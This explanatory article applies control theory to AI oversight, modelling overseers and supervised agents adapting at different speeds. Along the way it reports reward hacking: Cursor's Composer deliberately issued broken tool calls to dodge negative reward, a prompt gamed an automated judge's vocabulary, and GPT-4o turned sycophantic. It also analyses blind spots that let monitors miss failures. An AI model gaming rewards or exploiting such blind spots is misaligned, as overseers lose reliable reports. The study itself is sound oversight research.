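# Timescale Separation Between Overseers and the AI Systems They Supervise

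## Two systems that adapt to each other at different speeds

Timescale separation occurs when two systems act on each other but change at very different speeds. In a chemical reactor, for instance, the temperature shifts within minutes while the catalyst ages over months. AI supervision often has the same structure. An overseer, which may be a second model, a person or an institution, evaluates an AI system and adjusts its rewards, rules or permissions. The supervised system, called the agent, adapts to the overseer's current settings. New rules change what the agent does, and the agent's new behaviour gives the overseer reason to change the rules again. The overseer usually changes more slowly than the agent.

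An overseer has to both steer the agent and measure its behaviour. Steering works best when the agent has finished responding to one correction before the next arrives, which favours a slow overseer. But measuring the agent as it is now requires recent observations, which favours a fast one.

### A spam filter and a reward model

Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter once a month, and spammers revise their messages every day. When a new filter goes live, most of the old messages fail. The spammers try other wordings, and within a week or so they find some that get past the filter and keep using them. At the end of the month, the provider retrains on messages written to beat the filter it is about to replace. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes the result as a perpetual "arms race" and lists a faster deployment cycle among the possible defences. *SpamDam* (2024) tested text-message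 spam classifiers on messages from later quarters without retraining them, and found that their recall, the share of spam they catch, falls as the messages change.

Whether a spam filter is slow depends on how quickly senders adapt to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) uses spam filtering as its running example and considers both a slow and a fast filter. If a filter stays in place for many months, a sender does best to write for that filter. If the provider retrains it every couple of hours and senders adapt once a week, writing for the current filter is pointless because later versions will judge most of the week's mail.

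The AI counterpart is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, people first compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and it condenses any response into a single score. The language model in training, known as the policy, then shifts towards responses that score well. In symbols, training maximises

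E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward model's score, and KL a measure of how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model. The weight β sets how much that drift costs. The reward model is the overseer and the policy is the agent.

The extreme case of a slow overseer is a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls this fixed-evaluator adaptation and distinguishes it from co-adaptation, in which developers also repair the evaluator in response to what the policy does. Unlike a spammer, the policy doesn't have to intend to evade the evaluator. Training reinforces whatever scores well, which is enough to concentrate the policy on the reward model's mistakes.

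The score is a proxy reward, a measured quantity that the agent trains on and that stands in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Published definitions differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal one, under which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy hacks its proxy if it earns less true reward than a base policy does. Both definitions miss a case that matters for oversight, in which the score rises but quality does not change. Wahi reports a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's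 precision in identifying defects did not change, but the judge's approvals stopped being informative.

### Five clocks

"How fast does the agent change?" has at least five answers, and arguments about oversight often go wrong by mixing them.

Single actions, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message, happen on the shortest timescale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in the coding agent Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. One turn can contain many actions, so actions come faster than turns.

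An agent can also adapt through context and memory. If it hits an error, writes itself a note and changes its approach, it has adapted within the task without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). If the notes persist, the change carries over to later tasks. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database, and let it carry records of its earlier attempts forward in its context. Mean success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates brought it to 51.6%. The records also led the agent to look things up less and frequently skip inspecting and verifying the task at hand. These changes happened without weight updates, so an overseer who examined the agent only after such updates would have missed them.

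Weight updates set a third timescale, which varies widely between products. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs the evaluations and deploys the updated model. OpenAI released five major updates to its chatbot model GPT-4o in the model's first year, May 2024 to May 2025, or about one every ten weeks.

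The rewards and rules change on their own schedule. Some training methods adjust a penalty automatically after every update, while other changes wait for an engineer to notice something. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made to code, and it incurred no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its weights were updating several times a day, but Jackson and colleagues rewrote the reward function only after they saw on a chart that the editing rate was falling.

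Human and institutional review is generally the slowest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and it distinguishes approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review, which operate at different speeds. Correcting a problem takes further time after review finds it, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives dates for one case. An update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, began rolling out on Thursday, 24 April 2025. By Sunday the staff had concluded that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours.

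OpenAI's first correction, after three or four days, was quick compared with the ten weeks between major updates but very slow compared with a conversation, which may be over in minutes. It came too late to help anyone who acted on the model's bad advice that Friday. Similarly, a developer who glances at a coding agent every ten minutes is too slow to stop a single bad deletion but can check the agent thirty times between one Composer version and the next. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, build the separation into their mathematics by giving an agent's memory, parameters, tool outputs and goals each their own equation, and all but the memory their own delay.

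### Terms for speed and delay

A system's time constant, τ, is the time it takes to close about 63% of the gap to its resting point. The gap shrinks exponentially, so the fraction left after time t is e^(−t/τ), which is about 37% after one time constant and 5% after three. The timescale ratio, ε, is the agent's time constant divided by the overseer's, so a small ε means the overseer adapts much more slowly than the agent. If spam senders have a time constant of one day and the spam filter has one of 30 days, ε is about 0.03.

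The settled response is the behaviour the agent reaches if the overseer's settings stay fixed. For the spammers, it is the wording they settle on about a week after a new filter arrives. Zrnic and colleagues idealise this as the "best response", in which the agents find the exact optimum. The agent's behaviour before it settles is called a transient.

Three further quantities describe the overseer. The review interval is the time between successive reviews. The review delay is the time from the agent's behaviour to the correction based on it. A safety team that reads logs every morning but needs two weeks to get a rule changed has an interval of one day and a delay of at least fourteen, so it would gain little from reading the logs more often. Correction size is how much the overseer changes its settings per unit of error it observes.

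### Stable and informative

Stability and informative oversight are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A supervised system is stable if behaviour and settings both return to a resting point after a disturbance, such as a new model version or a new kind of task, with corrections that shrink instead of swinging back and forth or growing without limit. Oversight is informative if the overseer's measurements still describe the agent's behaviour, so that a real deterioration would show up in them.

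A model and its overseer can settle into a stable state that hides the model's failures, as happened with Cursor's Composer. Cursor originally discarded every training example in which the model issued an invalid tool call, that is, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to issue a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. With those failures missing from the reward data, training on the score did not push the model to change, and an overseer relying on that score had no error to correct. This could have continued indefinitely, but the engineers found the behaviour and began counting broken calls as failures. Wang and colleagues think such stable states are common. They argue that when evaluators and policies adapt to each other, the process often stabilises blind spots instead of removing them.

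A quick measurement can also be uninformative. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI had offline evaluations that generally looked good and a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. Only some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement at the time, in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, but it records how a reply felt, not the harm that such replies did to people over time.

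The reverse failure also occurs. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots under a limit on hazardous events, with a penalty that adjusted to the measured number of events. Although the measurement was sound, in one run the hazard count and the penalty kept rising and falling in response to each other throughout training.

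### The strictness model

That self-adjusting penalty is also the simplest useful model of an overseer and an agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty weight as "a learned price of constraint violation", which rises while violations exceed their budget and can fall once they drop below it. Stooke and colleagues write the process as a pair of differential equations: the agent follows its own objective minus the penalty, and the penalty weight grows at a rate proportional to the violation. With one kind of unwanted behaviour and straight-line responses, the pair becomes

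τ_a da/dt = d − c·s − a

τ_o ds/dt = a

Suppose a coding agent, if left alone, declares 12% of its tasks finished without running the tests. Its overseer reviews it monthly and tolerates a rate of 2%.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | unwanted behaviour, measured above the tolerated level | percentage points above 2% |
| s | the overseer's strictness | starts at 0 |
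| d | the agent's tendency without oversight, on the same scale as a | 12 − 2 = 10 points |
| c | responsiveness: how far the agent's settled behaviour falls per unit of strictness | 0.5 points |
| τ_a | the agent's time constant | 1 day |
| τ_o | the overseer's pace: the time in which a steady excess of one point adds one unit of strictness | 30 days |

The first equation describes the agent. When strictness s is held fixed, a moves towards d − c·s with time constant τ_a. This settled response is 10 points above the tolerated level when s = 0 and 6 points above it when s = 8.

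The second equation describes the overseer. Strictness rises while a is above zero, falls while a is below zero (meaning that the agent behaves better than it has to), and stays constant when a is zero. Strictness therefore works as a running total of past excess, which engineers call integral control. In the example, a begins at 10, so strictness grows by a third of a unit on the first day, which lowers the settled response by a sixth of a point.

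τ_o equals the overseer's time constant, in the 63% sense, only if the agent responds at once and c is 1. If the agent responds at once but c has another value, the time constant is τ_o/c. In the model, the timescale ratio is ε = τ_a/τ_o, and c is a separate factor.

The review interval and the correction size together determine τ_o. An overseer who reviews every T days and adds k units of strictness per point of excess behaves, on average, like the smooth equation with τ_o = T/k. Halving the correction size therefore slows the overseer as much as doubling the interval. Monthly reviews with k = 1 give the 30 days in the table. The equations do not include review delay or measurement noise.

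The pair is at its resting point when both rates of change are zero. The second equation then gives a = 0, and the first gives s = d/c. The coding agent ends up skipping its tests on 2% of tasks, under a strictness of 10/0.5 = 20. The overseer has to maintain that strictness, because the tendency d remains and would have its full effect again if strictness fell to zero. Neither time constant appears in the solution, so speed doesn't affect where the resting point is, though it can affect whether the pair reaches it and by what path.

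The resting point depends on c being positive. If strictness has no effect on the agent, s climbs forever and a stays at d. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), which trains a ride-hailing dispatcher, attaches the same condition to a step-by-step version of the second equation. In that version, a balancing penalty exists as long as some policy can meet the limit and violations fall when the penalty rises. In the paper's city-scale run, the penalty started near zero, climbed while the dispatcher broke the service limit, and levelled off in a narrow band. Practical versions usually stop the penalty from going below zero, as the update rule in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The model leaves out that floor, which makes no difference close to a resting point where s is well above zero.

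Suppose the measurement has a blind spot and misses a fixed amount b of the behaviour, for example because the agent runs a test that checks nothing and the log counts it as tested. The overseer then responds to a − b, and the resting point moves to a = b and s = (d − b)/c. With b at 6 points, the overseer's figures show the tolerated 2% while the true rate is 8%, and strictness stops at 8 when it should have reached 20. The equations for the visible behaviour a − b are the same as before, with d − b in place of d. The loop therefore settles, or fails to settle, exactly as it would with perfect measurement, so the overseer cannot detect b from the loop's motion.

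## Replacing a fast agent by its settled response

The strictness model has two differential equations, one for the agent's behaviour and one for the overseer's strictness. If the agent is much faster than the overseer, it spends almost all its time close to its settled response. A formula for that response can then replace the agent's equation, leaving only the overseer's to solve. Singular perturbation theory describes when this approximation works and how large its errors are.

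### Setting ε to zero

Let s be the overseer's settings and a the agent's behaviour, and measure time in units of the overseer's pace τ_o. The general form of the pair is

ds/dt = f(s, a)

ε da/dt = g(s, a)

where f describes how the overseer adjusts its settings and g describes how the agent adapts. Dividing the second equation by ε shows that the agent's behaviour changes at speed g/ε. When ε is small this speed is very high unless g is close to zero, so the behaviour moves quickly to a point where g is zero and then stays near it.

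Setting ε to zero removes the derivative from the second equation and leaves 0 = g(s, a). Solving this for a gives the settled response, a = h(s). Putting h(s) into the first equation gives the reduced model:

ds/dt = f(s, h(s))

*Applications of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems* (Kokotovic, 1983) illustrates the step with an electric motor, whose current reacts much faster than its speed. The small parameter is the motor's inductance. When the inductance is set to zero, an algebraic formula gives the current from the voltage and the speed, and only the speed still needs a differential equation. Kokotovic remarks that engineers had been making such simplifications long before they knew the theory.

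In the strictness model the settled response is h(s) = d − c·s, and the reduced model is

τ_o ds/dt = d − c·s

which is where the overseer's time constant of τ_o/c comes from.

The word "singular" refers to the lost derivative. The differential equation for a lets the agent start from any behaviour. Replacing it with the formula a = h(s) removes that freedom, so the reduced model is wrong at first whenever the agent starts away from its settled response. Kokotovic corrects this with a second time variable, measured in units of the agent's time constant. On that timescale the overseer's settings barely change, so one can hold them fixed and follow the agent alone as it approaches h(s). Adding this initial transient to the reduced model's prediction gives an approximation that holds from the start, with an error roughly proportional to ε.

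### Tikhonov's theorem

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proved the central result around 1950. Lobry, Sari and Touhami (1998), in *On Tykhonov's theorem for convergence of solutions of slow and fast systems*, give a careful modern version. Apart from technical requirements on smoothness, it has three conditions, which in the terms of oversight are:

- **An isolated settled response.** At each setting the overseer might use, no other settled response lies arbitrarily close to h(s).
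- **Stability at every fixed setting.** If the overseer holds its settings still, the agent returns to h(s) after a small disturbance. Some minimum size of disturbance must be recoverable at all settings.
- **A start within reach.** From its initial behaviour, the agent would move to h(s) if the overseer's initial settings stayed fixed.

Under these conditions, as ε shrinks, the overseer's true path approaches the path of the reduced model over any fixed period. The agent's behaviour approaches h(s) over the same period, except during an initial transient whose share of the period shrinks to zero. If the reduced model also has a stable resting point and the overseer starts in a state from which the model settles there, both approximations hold for all later time.

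Lobry and colleagues note that stability at each setting does not guarantee the minimum in the stability condition, although Tikhonov believed it did, and that later authors had to add the minimum as an assumption. An agent might settle under every set of rules in use and yet, as the rules approach some limit, recover only from smaller and smaller disturbances. Testing each rule set with one standard disturbance could miss this.

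### The strictness model solved exactly

Suppose the coding agent's tendency d is still 10 points above the tolerated 2%, but now c = 1, τ_a = 1 day and τ_o = 10 days, so ε = 0.1. A new version of the agent initially skips its tests on 22% of tasks, and strictness starts at zero. The excess a therefore starts at 20 points, while the settled response is 10 points.

The reduced model predicts an excess of 10e^(−0.1t) after t days. The initial transient adds 10e^(−t). The exact solution is 10e^(−0.113t) + 10e^(−0.887t).

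| Day | Reduced model | With initial transient | Exact excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The reduced model is off by half on day 0 and by less than half a point from day 3.

The exact rates come from looking for solutions proportional to e^(λt). Substituting this into the two equations gives τ_a·τ_o·λ² + τ_o·λ + c = 0, and hence

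λ = [−1 ± √(1 − 4cτ_a/τ_o)] / (2τ_a)

With the numbers above, λ is −0.113 or −0.887 per day. The slower rate corresponds to the reduced model's −0.1, and the faster one to the agent's own rate of −1. The true loop settles slightly faster than the reduced model predicts. This is because the agent lags behind its falling settled response while strictness rises, so the overseer sees a larger excess and tightens faster.

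The expression under the square root becomes negative when τ_o is less than 4cτ_a (four days here). Strictness then overshoots, and the pair swings around its resting point. The reduced model can't show these swings because it has only one equation and one rate.

### How small must ε be?

Tikhonov's theorem guarantees a good approximation when ε is small enough, but it doesn't give a threshold. Control theorists get one from Lyapunov functions. A system is stable if it has a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity like energy that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves.

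Finding one function for the agent and another for the overseer is not enough, as Doan (2020) explains in a study of noisy learning, *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Convergence and Finite-Time Performance*. The proof that the agent settles assumes that the overseer holds still, and the proof that the overseer settles assumes that the agent has already settled. Neither assumption is true in the coupled system, so one has to prove both results together.

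*Stability and Control of Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (Saberi, 1983), a doctoral thesis that Hassan Khalil supervised, combines two Lyapunov functions in a weighted sum. The first, V(s), is for the reduced model. The second, W(s, a), is for the agent under fixed settings and measures how far the agent is from its settled response. The composite function is (1 − w)V + wW, with w between 0 and 1. Saberi and Khalil (1984) published the method in a journal article, *Quadratic-type Lyapunov functions for singularly perturbed systems*.

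The argument then collects everything that makes the composite function fall and everything that could make it rise. Write ψ for the distance of the overseer's settings from rest and φ for the distance of the agent from its settled response. Five constants describe the system:

| Constant | Meaning | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α1 | how strongly the overseer returns to rest if the agent is always settled | V falls at least at rate α1ψ² |
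| α2 | how strongly the agent returns to its settled response under fixed settings | W falls at least at rate α2φ²/ε |
| β1 | how much an unsettled agent disturbs the overseer | adds at most β1ψφ to the rate of V |
| β2 | how much the overseer's own movement disturbs the agent, by shifting its settled response | adds at most β2ψφ to the rate of W |
| γ | how much the agent's deviation moves the settings and so shifts its own settled response | adds at most γφ² to the rate of W |

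If the agent's equation depends on ε in other ways as well, β2 and γ absorb that too. For a given weight, the composite function always falls if ε is below

α1α2 / (α1γ + [β1(1 − w) + β2w]² / [4w(1 − w)])

The weight w = β1/(β1 + β2) makes this as large as possible and gives

ε* = α1α2 / (α1γ + β1β2)

The two returning forces are in the numerator and the disturbances are in the denominator, so an agent and overseer that each return strongly and barely disturb each other can run at similar speeds. Saberi's first worked example has α1 = α2 = 1, γ = 2.64, β1 = 2.356 and β2 = 6, for which the formula gives 0.0596, matching the thesis. In the same example, a different weight certifies stability from a larger set of starting points than the weight that maximises ε*, but lowers the bound to 0.0534.

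In the strictness model, half the squared distance from rest serves as V and half the squared distance from the settled response as W. The constants are then α1 = c, α2 = 1, β1 = 1, β2 = c² and γ = c, so

ε* = c / (c² + c²) = 1/(2c)

The bound guarantees stability when τ_o is above 2cτ_a, which is two days in the example. An overseer whose τ_o stays above that threshold can use the reduced model knowing that the full loop will settle.

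### Separation is sufficient here, but not necessary

The strictness model is stable well beyond this guarantee. Both values of λ given by the formula have a negative real part for every positive τ_o, so the loop settles however fast the overseer is.

| τ_o | Exact behaviour of the loop | Does the bound guarantee stability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | no swings, slower rate 0.113 per day | yes |
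| 4 days | no swings, both rates 0.5 per day | yes |
| 3 days | swings, each 0.4% as large as the one before | yes |
| 1 day | swings, each 16% as large as the one before | no |
| 0.1 days | swings, each 60% as large as the one before | no |

Saberi points out that when ε exceeds ε*, either the system is unstable or the test is too coarse to detect its stability. Here the test is too coarse, because the bound adds the sizes of the two cross-disturbances, β1 and β2, as though both always increased the composite function. In the strictness model they have opposite signs and partly cancel. Saberi also gives a refinement that accounts for these signs, and it doubles the bound from 0.5 to 1 in a small example that happens to have the same constants as the strictness model with c = 1.

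A better choice of function removes the limit altogether. The quantity

E = c·τ_o·(s − d/c)² + τ_a·a²

changes at exactly the rate −2a², whatever the values of τ_o and τ_a. It falls whenever a is not zero, and a can remain at zero only at the resting point.

The table also shows that the swings die away at 0.5 per day for every τ_o below four days. The agent's time constant alone sets that rate, so reducing τ_o below 4cτ_a makes the loop swing more without settling it any sooner.

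Separation can matter more than this model suggests. Suppose the agent adapts in two successive one-day stages, for instance because a new rule changes its stored notes, which then change its behaviour. The same kind of calculation shows that the loop is now unstable when τ_o is below cτ_a/2, or half a day. Review delay can similarly destabilise a fast overseer. Overseers rarely know how many such stages an agent has, which is a good reason to keep τ_o well above the limit.

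Engineers face the same question when a controller slowly steers a physical system towards its best operating point. *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound of this type and tests it on two randomly generated systems. One became unstable only when the controller ran more than 10 times faster than the bound allowed, and the other only beyond 290 times. At 200 times the bound, the second system still converged, but much more slowly than its reduced model. A later survey, *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021), describes the approach as very general but potentially very conservative.

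Some systems need no timescale separation. In *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, Bianchi and Dörfler (2024) proved that a loop is stable at any controller speed if each side's pull towards its own resting point outweighs the other side's influence. The controller's gain sets its speed, and in one of their examples an earlier bound had allowed a gain of at most 10.1. At a gain of 100 the controller reached the optimum quickly after each disturbance. At much higher gains it still converged, but it overshot and oscillated.

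Bianchi and Dörfler's condition can always be met by adding a term to the controller's objective that penalises large inputs, but this makes the resting point worse. For an overseer, it could be much worse. Strictness does not decay by itself in the strictness model. To meet the condition, it would have to decay according to τ_o ds/dt = a − ρs, with ρ greater than c. The loop would then rest at an excess of ρd/(c + ρ), which is more than half of what the agent would do with no oversight. An overseer that wants to bring the excess to zero has to rely on another argument for stability, such as the function E or a slow pace.

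### Several settled responses

The reduced model can also fail when the agent has more than one settled response. Kokotovic notes that each response has its own reduced model, and Lobry and colleagues add that the agent's starting state determines which response it approaches.

An agent could acquire two settled responses through a self-reinforcing habit. If skipped checks produce records that encourage more skipping, an effect like the one Mirtaheri and colleagues saw, then frequent skipping and rare skipping could both persist under the same rules. A simple equation with this property is

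τ_a da/dt = 3a − a³ − s

with a in percentage points above the tolerated 2%, and s measured from some baseline level of strictness. For any s between −2 and 2 there are three values of a at which the behaviour stops changing. The agent moves away from the middle one after the slightest disturbance, so only the high and low ones are stable.

Suppose the overseer follows its usual rule, τ_o ds/dt = a, and the agent skips tests on 4% of tasks while s is at −2. The overseer tightens, and the rate falls slowly to 3% as s rises to 2. At that point the high settled response merges with the middle one and disappears, which breaks Tikhonov's isolation condition. Within days the rate drops to about 0%. The agent now does better than required, so the overseer relaxes, and the rate rises slowly to 1% as s falls back to −2. There the low settled response disappears, the rate jumps to 4%, and the cycle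 repeats.

When the overseer is slow, the cycle takes about 4.8τ_o, so slowing the overseer further spaces out the jumps but doesn't stop them. The pair has a resting point at the tolerated level, but it lies on the middle value, and the agent moves away from it. The current rules also no longer determine the agent's behaviour on their own. At s = 0 the agent may be skipping tests on 3.7% of tasks or on 0.3%, depending on what happened before, so an overseer that returns to last quarter's rules may not get the same behaviour as it did then.

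### An agent that never settles

An agent's behaviour may also keep changing indefinitely while the overseer's settings stay fixed. Lobry and colleagues list this among the possible outcomes for a fast system. For example, spam senders might rotate among several wordings, dropping each one as recipients learn to recognise it and bringing it back once they have forgotten it.

If the fast agent's behavior repeats in a cycle instead of settling, its average effect on the overseer over a full cycle can replace the settled response in the reduced model. This approximation, called averaging, is good over periods comparable with the overseer's time constant. It remains good for all later time if the averaged model converges to a stable resting point.

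Suppose the coding agent's rate of skipped tests swings one percentage point above and below its mean every two days. An overseer that follows the usual rule raises strictness on bad days and lowers it on good ones. These adjustments cancel over each cycle, and the overseer brings the mean to the tolerated 2%. The rate then swings between 1% and 3%, so the agent spends half its time over the limit.

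Averaging the agent's behaviour instead of the overseer's reaction can give the wrong answer. Suppose a different overseer tightens the rules after a bad day but never relaxes them after a good one. When the mean excess is zero, this overseer still records an average excess of 1/π, or about 0.32 points, because it ignores the good half of the cycle. It keeps tightening until even the worst day is within the limit, by which point the mean has fallen to 1%. Applying the overseer's rule to the average behaviour would wrongly predict that tightening stops once the mean reaches 2%.

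### Harm during the transient

Even when all of Tikhonov's conditions hold, the reduced model leaves out what the agent does before it settles. For example, in the strictness model with c = 1, τ_a = 1 day and τ_o = 10 days, the loop might be at rest, with strictness at 10 and the agent skipping tests on 2% of tasks, when the developer installs a new version of the agent. The new version will settle to the same behaviour under the same rules, but on its first day it skips tests on 12% of tasks.

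In the reduced model nothing happens, because strictness is already at its resting point. In the full model the rate takes about 2.7 days to come back down to 2%. In that time, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day completes about 84 more tasks without tests than the limit allows. Strictness rises by about 0.8 in response, and for the next few weeks the rate stays slightly below the limit, with a low of 1.3%. The later improvement exactly offsets the early excess, so the long-run average is on target, but this doesn't undo the harm if one of the 84 untested changes deleted a customer's data.

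The reduced model includes the harm that builds up while the overseer is learning how strict to be. Strictness is a running total of past excess, so the net excess accumulated between zero strictness and the resting point is always τ_o·d/c. In the example, that is 100 percentage-point days, or 1,000 untested tasks. Halving the overseer's speed doubles this total, so a slow overseer keeps the steering stable but allows more harm before the loop settles.

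*Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) gives conditions under which safety in the reduced model carries over to the full system. It starts from a controller that keeps the reduced model inside a safe region with some margin, and proves that the full system also stays inside if ε is small enough and the fast part starts close enough to its settled response. The closer the slow part is to the edge of the region, the less initial mismatch the guarantee allows.

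Their longer paper, *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (2026), shows that the guaranteed set of starting points grows as ε shrinks. It also tests the result on a simulated robot arm avoiding five obstacles, with the motor currents as the fast part. The controller enforced its margin on the reduced model throughout, but the arm stayed in the safe region only when the currents responded quickly, and broke the safety limits when they responded more slowly.

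The theorem applies only to limits on the slow variables. In AI oversight, these are the overseer's settings and any total that accumulates slowly, such as the amount of untested code in a product, which a result of this kind could help to cap. The theorem does not limit the agent's fast behaviour, such as a single destructive command, however large the timescale separation.

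## Learning at two speeds from noisy feedback

The equations for strictness and skipped tests assume that the overseer and the agent respond to exact quantities, but in practice both work from samples. If a coding agent skips its tests on 2% of tasks, an audit of one task gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%. The standard deviation of these estimates is 14 percentage points. An overseer that reacted fully to each audit would mostly be reacting to chance, so it has to adjust its strictness by only a small amount each time, called its step size.

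Stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951, is the theory of learning in small steps from noisy readings. The simplest example is a running average. If a learner's nth step covers 1/n of the gap between its current estimate and the newest reading, the estimate always equals the mean of all readings so far. Early readings move the estimate a lot, later ones hardly move it, and the noise averages out.

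### Two coupled updates

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed two such learners that depend on each other. With s for the overseer's settings and a for the agent's behaviour, the updates are

s_(n+1) = s_n + q_n · [f(s_n, a_n) + noise]

a_(n+1) = a_n + p_n · [g(s_n, a_n) + noise]

Both sides update at every n. They differ in speed only because the overseer's step size q_n is smaller than the agent's step size p_n. The standard theorem puts three conditions on the steps:

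- The sum of all p_n and the sum of all q_n are infinite. With a finite sum, a learner could run out of movement before it reached its resting point.
- The sums of p_n² and q_n² are finite. Each update adds noise with a variance proportional to the squared step, so a finite total lets the noise die away.
- The ratio q_n/p_n goes to zero.

The schedule q_n = 1/n and p_n = n^(−0.6) meets all three conditions. Steps of n^(−0.5) would fail the second, and steps of n^(−1.1) would fail the first.

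| Updates so far | Agent's step | Overseer's step | Ratio | Sum of agent's steps | Sum of overseer's steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 14 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 98 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.000001 | 0.0040 | 626 | 14.4 |

The sums measure how much time has passed for each learner. In the strictness model with c = 1, one unit of either sum is one time constant, so a million updates take the agent through 626 time constants and the overseer through only 14.

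The theorem also requires that the noise average zero, given everything that has happened so far, and that its variance not grow too fast as the system moves away from rest. Small changes in s and a must cause only proportionally small changes in f and g. If the settings stay fixed, the agent must approach a single settled response h(s) from any starting point. The reduced model must likewise approach a single resting point from any starting point. Borkar also assumed that both variables stay bounded. Under these conditions, the overseer's settings converge with probability one to the resting point of the reduced model, and the agent's behaviour converges to its settled response there.

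Assuming boundedness is awkward, because a noisy pair might diverge while its steps are still large. For a single learner, Borkar and Meyn's *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2000) derives boundedness from the stability of a related differential equation. Vidyasagar's *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves it for two coupled learners, using a weighted sum of two Lyapunov functions, as Saberi did.

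Vidyasagar also allows the feedback to be biased, as long as the bias fades quickly enough that its sum, weighted by the step sizes, stays finite. A permanent blind spot, such as a log that counts empty tests as real ones, doesn't meet this condition. More audits and smaller steps would remove the noise from the overseer's figures but wouldn't shrink the blind spot.

### Why the speeds separate

The proof tracks the pair on each of the two clocks in turn. Late in the process, one unit of time on the agent's clock contains about 1/p_n updates. Each update adds noise with a variance of order p_n², so the total variance is of order p_n and shrinks towards zero. The agent's path therefore approaches a solution of the noise-free equation da/dt = g(s, a).

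On the same clock, the overseer moves at a speed of order q_n/p_n, which also shrinks towards zero. The settings barely change while the agent adapts, so the gap between a_n and h(s_n) closes.

Each unit of the overseer's time spans more and more units of the agent's, so the agent is close to its settled response, h(s), almost all the time. Replacing a with h(s) turns the overseer's update into a noisy version of the reduced model. This noise also averages out, so the settings end up where the reduced model does.

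The ratio q_n/p_n corresponds to ε in Tikhonov's theorem, except that it keeps shrinking. It eventually falls below any threshold, so nobody has to calculate ε*. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, give this as the reason for the third condition, because how small the ratio must be depends on f and g, which are usually unknown.

In a more obvious procedure, the overseer waits until the agent has settled, makes one change and waits again. This is sound, but the waits have to keep getting longer. With two step sizes, the overseer and the agent can both learn from every piece of feedback.

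### How quickly the errors shrink

For linear systems with independent noise, Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that the overseer's mean squared error eventually falls in proportion to q_n, and the agent's mean squared distance from its settled response falls in proportion to the larger p_n.

If the feedback on each side of the strictness model has a standard deviation of 10 points, with c = 1 and the schedule above, their formulas give the overseer's settings a variance of 200/n after n updates and the agent's distance from its settled response a variance of 50·n^(−0.6). The typical errors are 0.14 for the overseer and 0.45 for the agent after 10,000 updates, and 0.014 and 0.11 after a million.

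These figures depend on the agent responding strongly enough. With steps of 1/n, the overseer's initial error shrinks as n^(−c). If c is only 0.2, about 6% of that error remains after a million updates, which is much larger than the error from noise. Steps of 5/n would fix this. An overseer whose corrections have little effect therefore needs larger steps, even though it is meant to update more slowly than the agent.

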